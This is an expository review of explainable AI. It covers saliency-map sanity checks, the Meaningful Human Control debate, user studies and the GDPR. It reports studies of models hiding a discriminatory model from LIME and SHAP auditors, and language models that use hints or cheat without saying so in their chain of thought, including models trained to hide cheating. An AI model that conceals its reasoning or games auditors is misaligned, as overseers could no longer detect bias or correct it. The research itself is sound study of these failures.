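Saliency maps, a common way to explain image classifiers, mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most, often by calculating how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network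 can memorise the labels but cannot learn what distinguishes kinds of object, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient method passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but whether each pixel counted for or against the classification had become essentially random. A doctor seeing such a map could easily think it showed what the network had found.

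Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of these failures may come from the choice of images. The digit is the only object in a picture of a handwritten digit, so a map for a random network and a correct map for a trained one may both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Both the gradient method and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and produced different maps for a random network.

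Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad, since both kinds pass it on suitable tasks. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier and finds that the maps change greatly when the parameters are randomised. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test cannot establish that, because a map could change whenever the parameters change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

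### Models built to deceive the explainer

A company might want its explanations to be false. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how it could arrange this by exploiting the altered copies that both methods rely on. These copies often look unlike real data, so a second program can learn to recognise them. The company can then deploy a classifier $e$ that behaves in two ways:

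$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like an altered copy} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a discriminatory model that makes the decisions about real people, and $\psi$ is a harmless model that produces most of the decisions the explanation method receives.

One dataset contained records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The researchers built a model that judged their credit risk by gender alone, and a harmless one that used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the loan rate as the most important feature for 91 per cent of the test applicants. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP, which still failed to rank gender first for 85 per cent of them. On a dataset of criminal defendants, where the hidden model used only race, the attack kept race from ranking first in every LIME explanation and in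 84 per cent of SHAP explanations.

The attack has limits. The version designed to fool SHAP gave the same decision as the discriminatory model for only 80 per cent of the loan applicants, so the company would have had to give up some of its discrimination to hide the rest. Classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a company would need to know which method an auditor would use. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend against the same attack, so researchers evidently still considered it a problem.

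An auditor could also have exposed the disguised loan model without any explanation method, by comparing its decisions for men and women. The version designed for LIME made exactly the same decisions on real applicants as the original, which put all the men in one risk category and all the women in the other. This supports the case for relying on testing, at least for groups that testers think to compare. Explanations from a company with something to hide are weak evidence of fairness unless an outsider can also examine the decisions.

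### When the methods disagree

Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan denial for which two explanations differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it.

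The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For each prediction, they measured how many of the top features each pair of methods shared, and whether the two methods gave those features the same rank and the same sign. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which has 20 features, than on the data about criminal defendants, which has seven. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, whereas two gradient methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

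Some of the apparent agreement would be expected by chance. On the defendant data, the researchers compared the top five features out of seven. Two random lists of five would share an average of $5 \times 5/7 \approx 3.6$ features, a score of 0.71.

Two explanations can disagree and both be true. Suppose a model's refusal score falls as savings rise to £10,000 and then climbs a little. An applicant with £12,000 in savings scores lower than the average applicant, so SHAP counts the savings in her favour. A gradient method counts them against her because it measures the effect of a slight increase. Each result is correct for what the method measures. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues more generally that many kinds of explanation of a system are equally legitimate but not equally useful to everyone. An applicant deciding whether to save more needs the gradient result,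 while an auditor studying why she scored below average needs the SHAP result.

A practitioner who doesn't know which question each method answers may pick the explanation she prefers. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

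*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. In the loan case, the methods would agree if debt and postcode did not interact. The applicant's score with both factors would then be 0.60 instead of 0.80, and LIME and SHAP would each give 0.20 to debt and 0.30 to the postcode, whatever weights LIME put on the artificial copies. Training for agreement could be worthwhile if it produces a model that is easier to describe. But agreement alone is not evidence that the explanations are true to the model, because two methods that use similar artificial copies can make the same mistake.

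### What attributions cannot reveal

The savings example is an instance of a general result. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) that a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reveal how a model behaves near a case. These methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. They are also linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.

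Suppose a model uses only one feature, savings. Its average refusal score is 0.40, and it gives an applicant with £12,000 in savings a score of 0.60. Completeness then requires savings to receive an attribution of 0.20. Two models can both fit this description, and so give the same attribution, even if saving another £500 would lower her score under one and raise it under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features, provided the family of possible models is flexible enough, as neural networks are. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide whether more savings would help can do no better than a random guess.

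The theorem does not show that SHAP values are miscalculated. It also covers every model in a flexible family, and the models that banks train may be smoother than the worst cases. But a bank that turned SHAP values into advice would be relying on an assumption about its model that the values do not support. It could instead test the model directly by rerunning the application with another £500 in savings. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that repeated evaluations can do better than complex attribution methods once the question is specified.

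*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for much simpler functions that contain a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing effects to groups of features. For the loan applicant, this would mean reporting 0.20 for debt, 0.30 for the postcode and 0.20 for the two together. A reader could reconstruct the whole table from those numbers and the starting score of 0.10, but not from the two SHAP values. However, 20 features form more than a million possible groups, so a usable explanation has to leave most of them out, and someone must check that the omitted groups did not matter.

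### Reasons that language models give

Users can ask a language model for its reasons, and many recent models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer. A model assessing loan applications for a bank might write that debt payments of 45 per cent of income leave too little room for another loan. This explanation is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but the model produces it like any other text, by predicting words, and nothing guarantees that it describes what determined the decision.

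Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported these biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern.

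Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or a file that appeared to contain the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether it mentioned this in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were usually longer than those that included it, so a long, detailed explanation was not a sign of a faithful one.

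They also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer a hint pointed to. It learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

A model's explanation can be wrong even when the prompt contains no hint for it to leave out. Lindsey's team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had probably learned that description from people's written explanations of arithmetic.

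Later research suggests that chains of thought are more revealing on harder tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that intermediate steps are much harder to hide when the model needs to write them out to complete the task. The research organisation METR gave models harder hints that they had to work through, and found that the chains of thought then nearly always revealed their use of the hints. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that monitors that read a model's chain of thought detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about length, since a model that thinks for longer may reveal more overall even though its longest passages sometimes omit a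 hint.

Training can reduce these benefits. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A bank that rewarded a model for explanations its reviewers liked might get a similar result. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

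Anyone with access to the lending system can test a stated reason the way the researchers tested hints. Suppose the language model gives the scores in the table and writes that it refused the applicant because of her debt. The developers change only her postcode, and the model approves the loan. The stated reason was true, since the model would also have approved her with ordinary debt, but it left out her postcode, which was equally decisive. If the model had still refused her with ordinary debt, the developers would have had grounds to doubt the stated reason altogether.

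A fluent explanation can be useful even before anyone has tested it. The loan officer can ask whether debt payments of 45 per cent are a good reason to refuse a loan. If so, she may have a justification for the refusal, but she cannot tell from the model's explanation whether the debt, the postcode or both produced that refusal.

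## Whether human control depends on explanation

Suppose the loan officer can overrule the model but can't tell whether debt, postcode or both produced a refusal. She has little to go on when deciding whether to overrule it. Ethicists and regulators often demand "meaningful human control" over AI systems, which means that people can steer a system's decisions and fairly be held answerable for them. Robbins thinks the main purpose of the explicability principle is to preserve such control. Other philosophers believe that people can control a system without being able to explain its individual decisions, partly because they understand control differently.

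### From weapons to loan applications

The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. The group's principle is that "humans not computers and their algorithms" should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Campaigners feared that autonomous weapons would confuse civilians with combatants, and that there might be nobody to fairly blame after an unlawful killing. Philosophers call this second problem a responsibility gap.

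Many governments and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out what it required, though they agreed that having a person present was not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but she doesn't control the attack in any useful sense. Philosophers and engineers have since applied the idea to driverless cars, medicine and hiring. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older term too political.

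Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* connects the two principles by arguing that opacity makes it harder for a weapon's user to predict what it will do, and harder for others to hold anyone to account afterwards. Legally requiring explicability would prohibit weapons that work in certain ways, give states a basis for examining new weapons, and help courts judge how people used the permitted ones.

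A commander needs to know before launch how a weapon behaves in places like the one where she plans to use it, whereas a court needs to know afterwards why it struck a particular building. An explanation of the strike could help the court assign blame, but it would come too late to give the commander control.

### The power to overrule

Robbins describes control as the power to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. He thinks people who demand explicability have this kind of control in mind, though he doesn't claim it is the best account of control. On this view, an officer who can't see why the model refused an applicant has the means to overrule the refusal but no basis for doing so.

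Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turn this thought into an argument about responsibility. They imagine a manager, Herbert, who uses a program to help choose job candidates. The program ranks April low because she is a Black woman. Since a trustworthy body has accredited the program, Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased, and he rejects her. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. They compare him to someone who switches on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for switching on the light but not for the electrocution. By the same reasoning, Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination.

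April would have trouble blaming the developers instead, because many people contribute to such a program, and they may have built the least biased one possible without being able to foresee its rare failures. Baum and colleagues think it matters that someone is responsible. People who can expect blame have a reason to take care, and April, who was wronged by a system that people set up, should be able to demand an apology from one of them. They therefore want a person to make the final decision after seeing an explanation of the program's recommendation. If the explanation cited April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might recognise a historically Black university and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the program ranked similar candidates. He would still miss a stand-in for race that nobody had heard of, and Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations make this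 kind of knowledge easier to get.

They also consider a case where the person and the program disagree. Herbert would have put April in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons, but the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary either way.

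Track records seem to offer a way out, and some arithmetic shows how far they go. Suppose the loan officer judges a proportion $h$ of applications correctly, the model judges a proportion $m$ correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether to lend, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the model is

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h) + h(1-m)}.$$

If the officer and the model are each right 80 per cent of the time, the model is right in half of the cases where they disagree, and she might as well toss a coin. If the model's accuracy rises to 90 per cent, it is right in about 69 per cent of those cases. She should then defer to it whenever they disagree, so her power to overrule it makes no difference. Baum and colleagues concede that track records sometimes show which of the two to trust, but point out that the records may be equally good or, as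 in hiring, hard to establish.

To do better than a fixed rule, the officer needs information about the particular case, and an explanation is only one source of it. She may know that the applicant's debts will be paid off next month and that the form had no question about this. She can then overrule the refusal with good reason, even if all she knows about the model is which facts it received. The model's output might also include a confidence score. The argument from disagreement therefore supports giving overseers more than a bare recommendation, but it does not show that they need an explanation.

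Discrimination is a stronger case for explanation, because neither a confidence figure nor a fact missing from the form would reveal that the postcode had influenced the decision. Baum and colleagues recommend "reason explanations", which name the few most relevant pieces of information the system relied on. They call these the system's motivating reasons, meaning only that the information plays a certain role in producing the output, not that the system is aware of anything. They insist that the explanation cite what really contributed, a condition that many current methods do not reliably meet.

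They also accept exceptions. A driverless car may have no time to explain an emergency to its passenger before handing over control. If such cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, it may be right to use them even though nobody is directly responsible for a particular crash.

### Control through justification

Brand, in *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI*, argues more briefly for the same conclusion, that meaningful human control requires explainable AI. On Brand's account, explanations let people justify what they do in morally important situations. Being able to justify an action makes a person responsible for it, and that responsibility brings meaningful human control.

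The argument is weakest where it moves from explanation to justification, because the officer could justify a refusal by citing the applicant's debts without knowing what the model did. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that openness about an algorithm's inner workings is less useful than what they call justifiability, the algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. They think justifiability does more for fair procedure, trust, and people's ability to contest decisions and plan around them.

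An officer with a sound justification for each refusal would control the bank's decisions better than one with an accurate description of a computation she couldn't evaluate. But the first officer could have good reasons for the correct refusals without knowing that the model was also rejecting solvent people because of their postcode. To correct the model, somebody at the bank has to find out what its decisions depend on. Brand's argument is therefore more convincing for control over a system's future decisions than for responsibility for a single refusal.

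Brand has also defended explanation on grounds other than control. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) present it as part of the duties people owe one another, which help sustain a reciprocal relationship between the people AI affects. That argument would hold even if explanations were useless to overseers.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an account of control in which no one has to approve individual decisions. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions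 to systems of machines, people and institutions. In the loan case, the system includes the model, the officer and the bank's lending policy.

The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with "if it were the case" statements, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the bank's reason for refusing people is that they could not keep up the payments, two statements should hold:

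- If the applicant could not keep up the payments, the system would refuse her.
- If she could keep them up, the system would not refuse her for being unable to pay.

Both should hold in a wide range of circumstances, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable margin of error. The system must also adjust when people's reasons change. If the bank decided that medical debts should no longer count against anyone, the system should stop counting them.

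The model that gave the applicant a refusal score of 0.80 does badly by this standard. With the same debts and an ordinary postcode she would have scored 0.30 and received the loan, so the model gives different scores to people who are equally able to pay. The bank could discover this by changing the postcodes on thousands of old applications and running them through the model again. It would not have to explain any particular refusal, and it could restore tracking by correcting the model or changing how the officer uses it.

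A system can meet the tracking condition and still serve bad ends. A bank could build a model that perfectly implemented its wish to exclude an ethnic minority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander clearly to blame.

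Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand two things. She must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Suppose the bank's developers know that the model is unreliable for people who have recently arrived in the country, but assume that the officers will allow for this. The officers know that they are responsible for refusals, but nobody has told them about the weakness. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, so the condition fails. Training the officers to understand the weakness would satisfy it.

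On this account, explaining single decisions is not sufficient for control. A bank might give an officer a perfect explanation of every refusal but no authority to change anything, and the model would go on using postcodes. Such explanations also seem unnecessary if tests show that the system responds to the right considerations and a trained person answers for it. Baum and colleagues read the account this way, and are less optimistic that it can secure responsibility for fully automated decisions.

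Human control still requires some intelligibility, however. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the framework leaves open whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it typically behaves or knowing its inner logic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that users must check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft, and that designers must make such checks feasible. Tracking must also be demonstrable, but testers can vary only the facts they think of varying. In the pneumonia project, the readable asthma rule, not the accuracy scores, showed that the predictions did not track the hospital's reason for admitting people, which was to treat those in most danger.

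Kozlovski also distinguishes kinds of responsibility that can be confused under the word "answerable". Herbert might be the right person to ask for an account of April's rejection without deserving blame for it. Explanation matters most directly to giving that account, since an officer who can't find out why the model refused an applicant can't tell her. A head of lending who understands the model's general behaviour could satisfy the tracing condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, and still be as unable as the officer to tell the applicant why she was refused.

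### Limits set in advance

Wood argues that people can control a system they cannot supervise while it runs. Some definitions of meaningful human control require a person to oversee each action, and he calls these "bans in disguise" because no fully autonomous system could satisfy them. He thinks soldiers can keep control by setting limits before they deploy a weapon, such as where it may operate and what it may attack. A bank could similarly let its model decide only small loans, withhold postcodes from it and send borderline cases to a loan officer.

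Wood also denies that control requires tracking. A thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable might lower the temperature because he is wearing a thick sweater, even though a colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to visit. The thermostat would have failed to respond to a moral reason, but Wood says that it would still be under the owner's control and that the owner would be at fault for not thinking of his colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the owner is part of the system, which did fail to respond. But it would be strange to call the owner's forgetfulness a loss of human control over his heating.

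The example works partly because the owner knows what the thermostat is for and roughly what it will do. A bank that trains a model on old loans knows that the model predicts repayment, but may not know that it treats two neighbourhoods differently. Wood distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems to which users hand over their will. A learned lending model seems to be a mix of the two, since the bank chose the aim of avoiding bad loans but nobody there decided that an address should count. The bank can limit the harm with rules set in advance, provided it can predict how the model will behave within them. Testing may be enough to predict this, but if it isn't, Article 36's worry about opacity applies.

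Kozlovski raises a problem for tracking that better predictions would not solve. Suppose the bank can fund one more loan and has two applicants, one with lower debts and the other with a steadier job, and neither is the better choice overall. A system that tracks reasons should act on their balance, but here that balance does not settle the choice. The model will still score one applicant lower. An explanation could show that it gave more weight to the job, but nobody at the bank chose that weight, and the bank's reasons do not require it. Kozlovski argues that such cases are a problem for tracing too. The bank could have the model flag near ties and leave them to the officer, who would then at least have made the decision she is responsible for.

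### Whether explanations help people catch errors

If control is the power to overrule particular decisions, its value depends partly on how people use it. Explanations should help people reject wrong outputs and keep right ones. Experiments can measure whether they do, and by 2024 the results were mostly discouraging.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had about 1,600 online workers judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The workers and the AI together sometimes did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

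In a similar test, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps marking the areas of the X-ray behind its prediction. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These reduced accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. These maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, but few clinicians seem to have taken this as a warning.

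Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more hopeful result the same year, in five experiments with 731 participants. People had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easy to check. Explanations that were harder to check helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also made them rely less on bad advice. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A heat map takes a lot of effort to check, because the reader must still work out whether the marked area justifies the diagnosis.

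*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared heat maps with written explanations among 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. The written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, and adding heat maps reduced this overreliance. In the same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

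### Explanations from language models

These studies mostly used heat maps, highlighted words or short texts, while current language models can write a full argument for an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such arguments in three experiments.

In one of them, 27 people solved puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from another model. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, when they saw the explanation. But the explanation made them more confident. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the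 AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 people to five groups, one of which worked without AI. They chose ten puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People without AI got 24.6 per cent right. The groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent right, and the kind of help they received made no significant difference. People who read a text explanation corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw the probability it gave to each option corrected 37.5 per cent. With 20 people in each group, that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of the other options, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, though the researchers worked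 out the rule only after the experiment.

The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty people answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, whose answers were again right on six questions and wrong on four.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
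| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations improved both columns, which persuasion alone could not have done. People who read them were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60 per cent on its own, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The groups were small, and because nobody worked unaided, the study cannot show how much the AI's answer helped by itself.

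The difference between the tasks may come from how much effort it takes to check the explanations. An LSAT question contains a short argument in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and notice a gap. To check a written explanation of a pattern of shapes, the reader has to find the pattern again. This would fit the maze experiments, though Cohen and colleagues did not test it directly.

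The explanations may also have helped for a reason unrelated to how the AI reached its answer. The experts who wrote some of them knew nothing about the AI's reasoning, and nobody checked whether the language model's own explanations were faithful. Readers received a proposed justification in the sense used earlier, a case for an answer that they could judge on its merits.

In a 2026 trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to review cases with or without help from a language model and collected 2,020 assessments. Radiologists who had help saw the model's diagnosis alone, a list comparing possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary, the step-by-step reasoning led to the most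 accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model. The lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital, also warns that short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence.

An increase in average accuracy does not by itself show that people have become better at catching errors. Suppose an AI is right about 80 patients and wrong about 20, and a persuasive text makes doctors accept its advice for another tenth of each group. They then accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, so their average accuracy rises even though they reject fewer of the AI's mistakes. The finding about appropriate reliance therefore matters more for control than the finding about accuracy.

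A study of chest imaging by Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University, published in August 2026, illustrates the danger. According to RT Medical, ten readers interpreted images from 100 patients, first alone and then with one of two language models, the better of which was right in 76 per cent of cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better-written reasoning made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones. Expertise gave readers some protection against wrong suggestions, more than confidence did. Explanations may therefore be most useful to doctors who already know enough to evaluate them.

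In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people without such expertise had trouble judging whether eight AI answers were correct, though they earned 25 cents for each good judgement. The study measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 64.5 per cent of answers, and 41.9 per cent of those were wrong. Those who saw a summary accepted 58.5 per cent, of which 43.6 per cent were wrong. False trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning, but because people accepted more answers with it, they accepted a wrong answer in about 27 per cent of all judgements, compared with 26 per cent with the summary.

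*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning that models gave about moral situations and varied how confident that reasoning sounded. People tended to trust reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, even if the reasoning was flawed, and a confident tone made them less likely to notice the errors.

### From short tasks to a bank's decisions

Such experiments test whether particular formats of explanation help people in tasks with known answers, usually in a single session. The philosophical claim is that someone who oversees decisions needs access to the reasons for them. This claim could still be true even if clinicians overlook a heat map, because the heat map may not give them the reasons, and people may need training or time to use a better explanation. The experiments do refute the assumption that receiving an explanation is enough to put a person in control.

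They also used unusually unreliable AI. To observe enough mistakes, Cohen and colleagues chose questions on which it was wrong 40 per cent of the time, whereas a bank would hardly buy such a model. If an AI is right with probability $p$, people accept its right answers at rate $a$, and they correct its wrong ones at rate $r$, their accuracy is

$$pa + (1-p)r.$$

The people who read the language model's LSAT explanations had $a = 0.892$ and $r = 0.475$. At those rates, they would do better than the AI alone only if it were right less than about 81 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, their accuracy would be about 87 per cent, because they would reject many more right answers than wrong ones. People would probably defer more to an AI they knew to be that accurate, but they might then correct fewer of its mistakes.

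A bank with a very accurate model might therefore make fewer errors if the officer never overruled it. The bank would need other reasons to keep her, for instance that she can spot a discriminatory pattern, consider a fact the form left out, or answer to the applicant for the refusal. No experiment described here measured how well explanations help her do those things. To spot the pattern or give an honest answer, she would need to know what the model had actually relied on, and she could not learn that from a persuasive argument for its output.

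## Who is owed an explanation and what the law requires it to contain

The loan officer has some power over the model's decisions, but the applicant gets only a refusal letter. Robbins holds that an explanation meant to secure human control is owed to the person who uses the algorithm, here the officer. Others hold that the applicant is owed enough of an explanation to contest the refusal or get a different result next time, and Cheon thinks explicability should serve both the officer and the applicant. Lawmakers have mostly started with the applicant.

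### What each of them could do with it

Robbins doubts that an applicant could evaluate an explanation. If the bank told her that a high debt-to-income ratio counted against her, he says, she would find this interesting but could not tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. She would need someone who knows lending to judge that, just as a patient relies on a physician to judge the grounds for a diagnosis. In a footnote, however, he accepts that people should sometimes receive explanations for other ethical purposes, most notably to contest incorrect decisions or find out what to change. He therefore disagrees with the applicant's defenders mainly about the purpose of the explicability principle, and much less about whether the bank should tell her anything.

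He also underestimates what the applicant could judge. She can spot a wrong debt figure without knowing anything about lending. The officer knows more about acceptable ratios but has only the file to go on. The applicant can also take the explanation to an adviser who knows about lending.

There is some evidence that lay people can evaluate explanations. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an explanation of a system designed to sort Austrian job-seekers by their chances of finding work. Participants could then discuss whether the system was fair, though some did so in much more depth than others. Everyone received some form of explanation, so the study cannot show how well they would have managed without one.

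What an explanation should contain depends on what the recipient has to do. In the loan case, the applicant's refusal score of 0.80 would have fallen below the cut-off of 0.50 if either their debt or their postcode had been ordinary.

| Recipient | Task | Useful content |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Decide whether to uphold the refusal | Debt and postcode together produced the score, and either one alone would not have led to a refusal |
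| Applicant contesting the refusal | Show that it was mistaken or unlawful | The debt figure on file, the fact that her postcode counted against her, and whom to ask for a review |
| Applicant planning to reapply | Change something and succeed | With ordinary debt she would have got the loan |
| Regulator | Decide whether the bank may keep using the model | How scores change when postcodes change across thousands of applications, and who lives in each area |

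The applicant can hardly move house to get a loan, so learning that her postcode counted against her doesn't help her reapply, though it may be her best ground for a complaint. She can act on the debt figure, but it gives her no ground for complaint if it is accurate. If the bank retrains its model while she is paying off her debts, she may still not get the loan after following the explanation.

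Taylor points out that an explanation can be useful even to someone who cannot contest or change a decision. A person who learns that a health insurer rejected her because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains three passages that bear on explanation:

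- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.
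- Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences.
- Recital 71 says that safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". One of its examples of an automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

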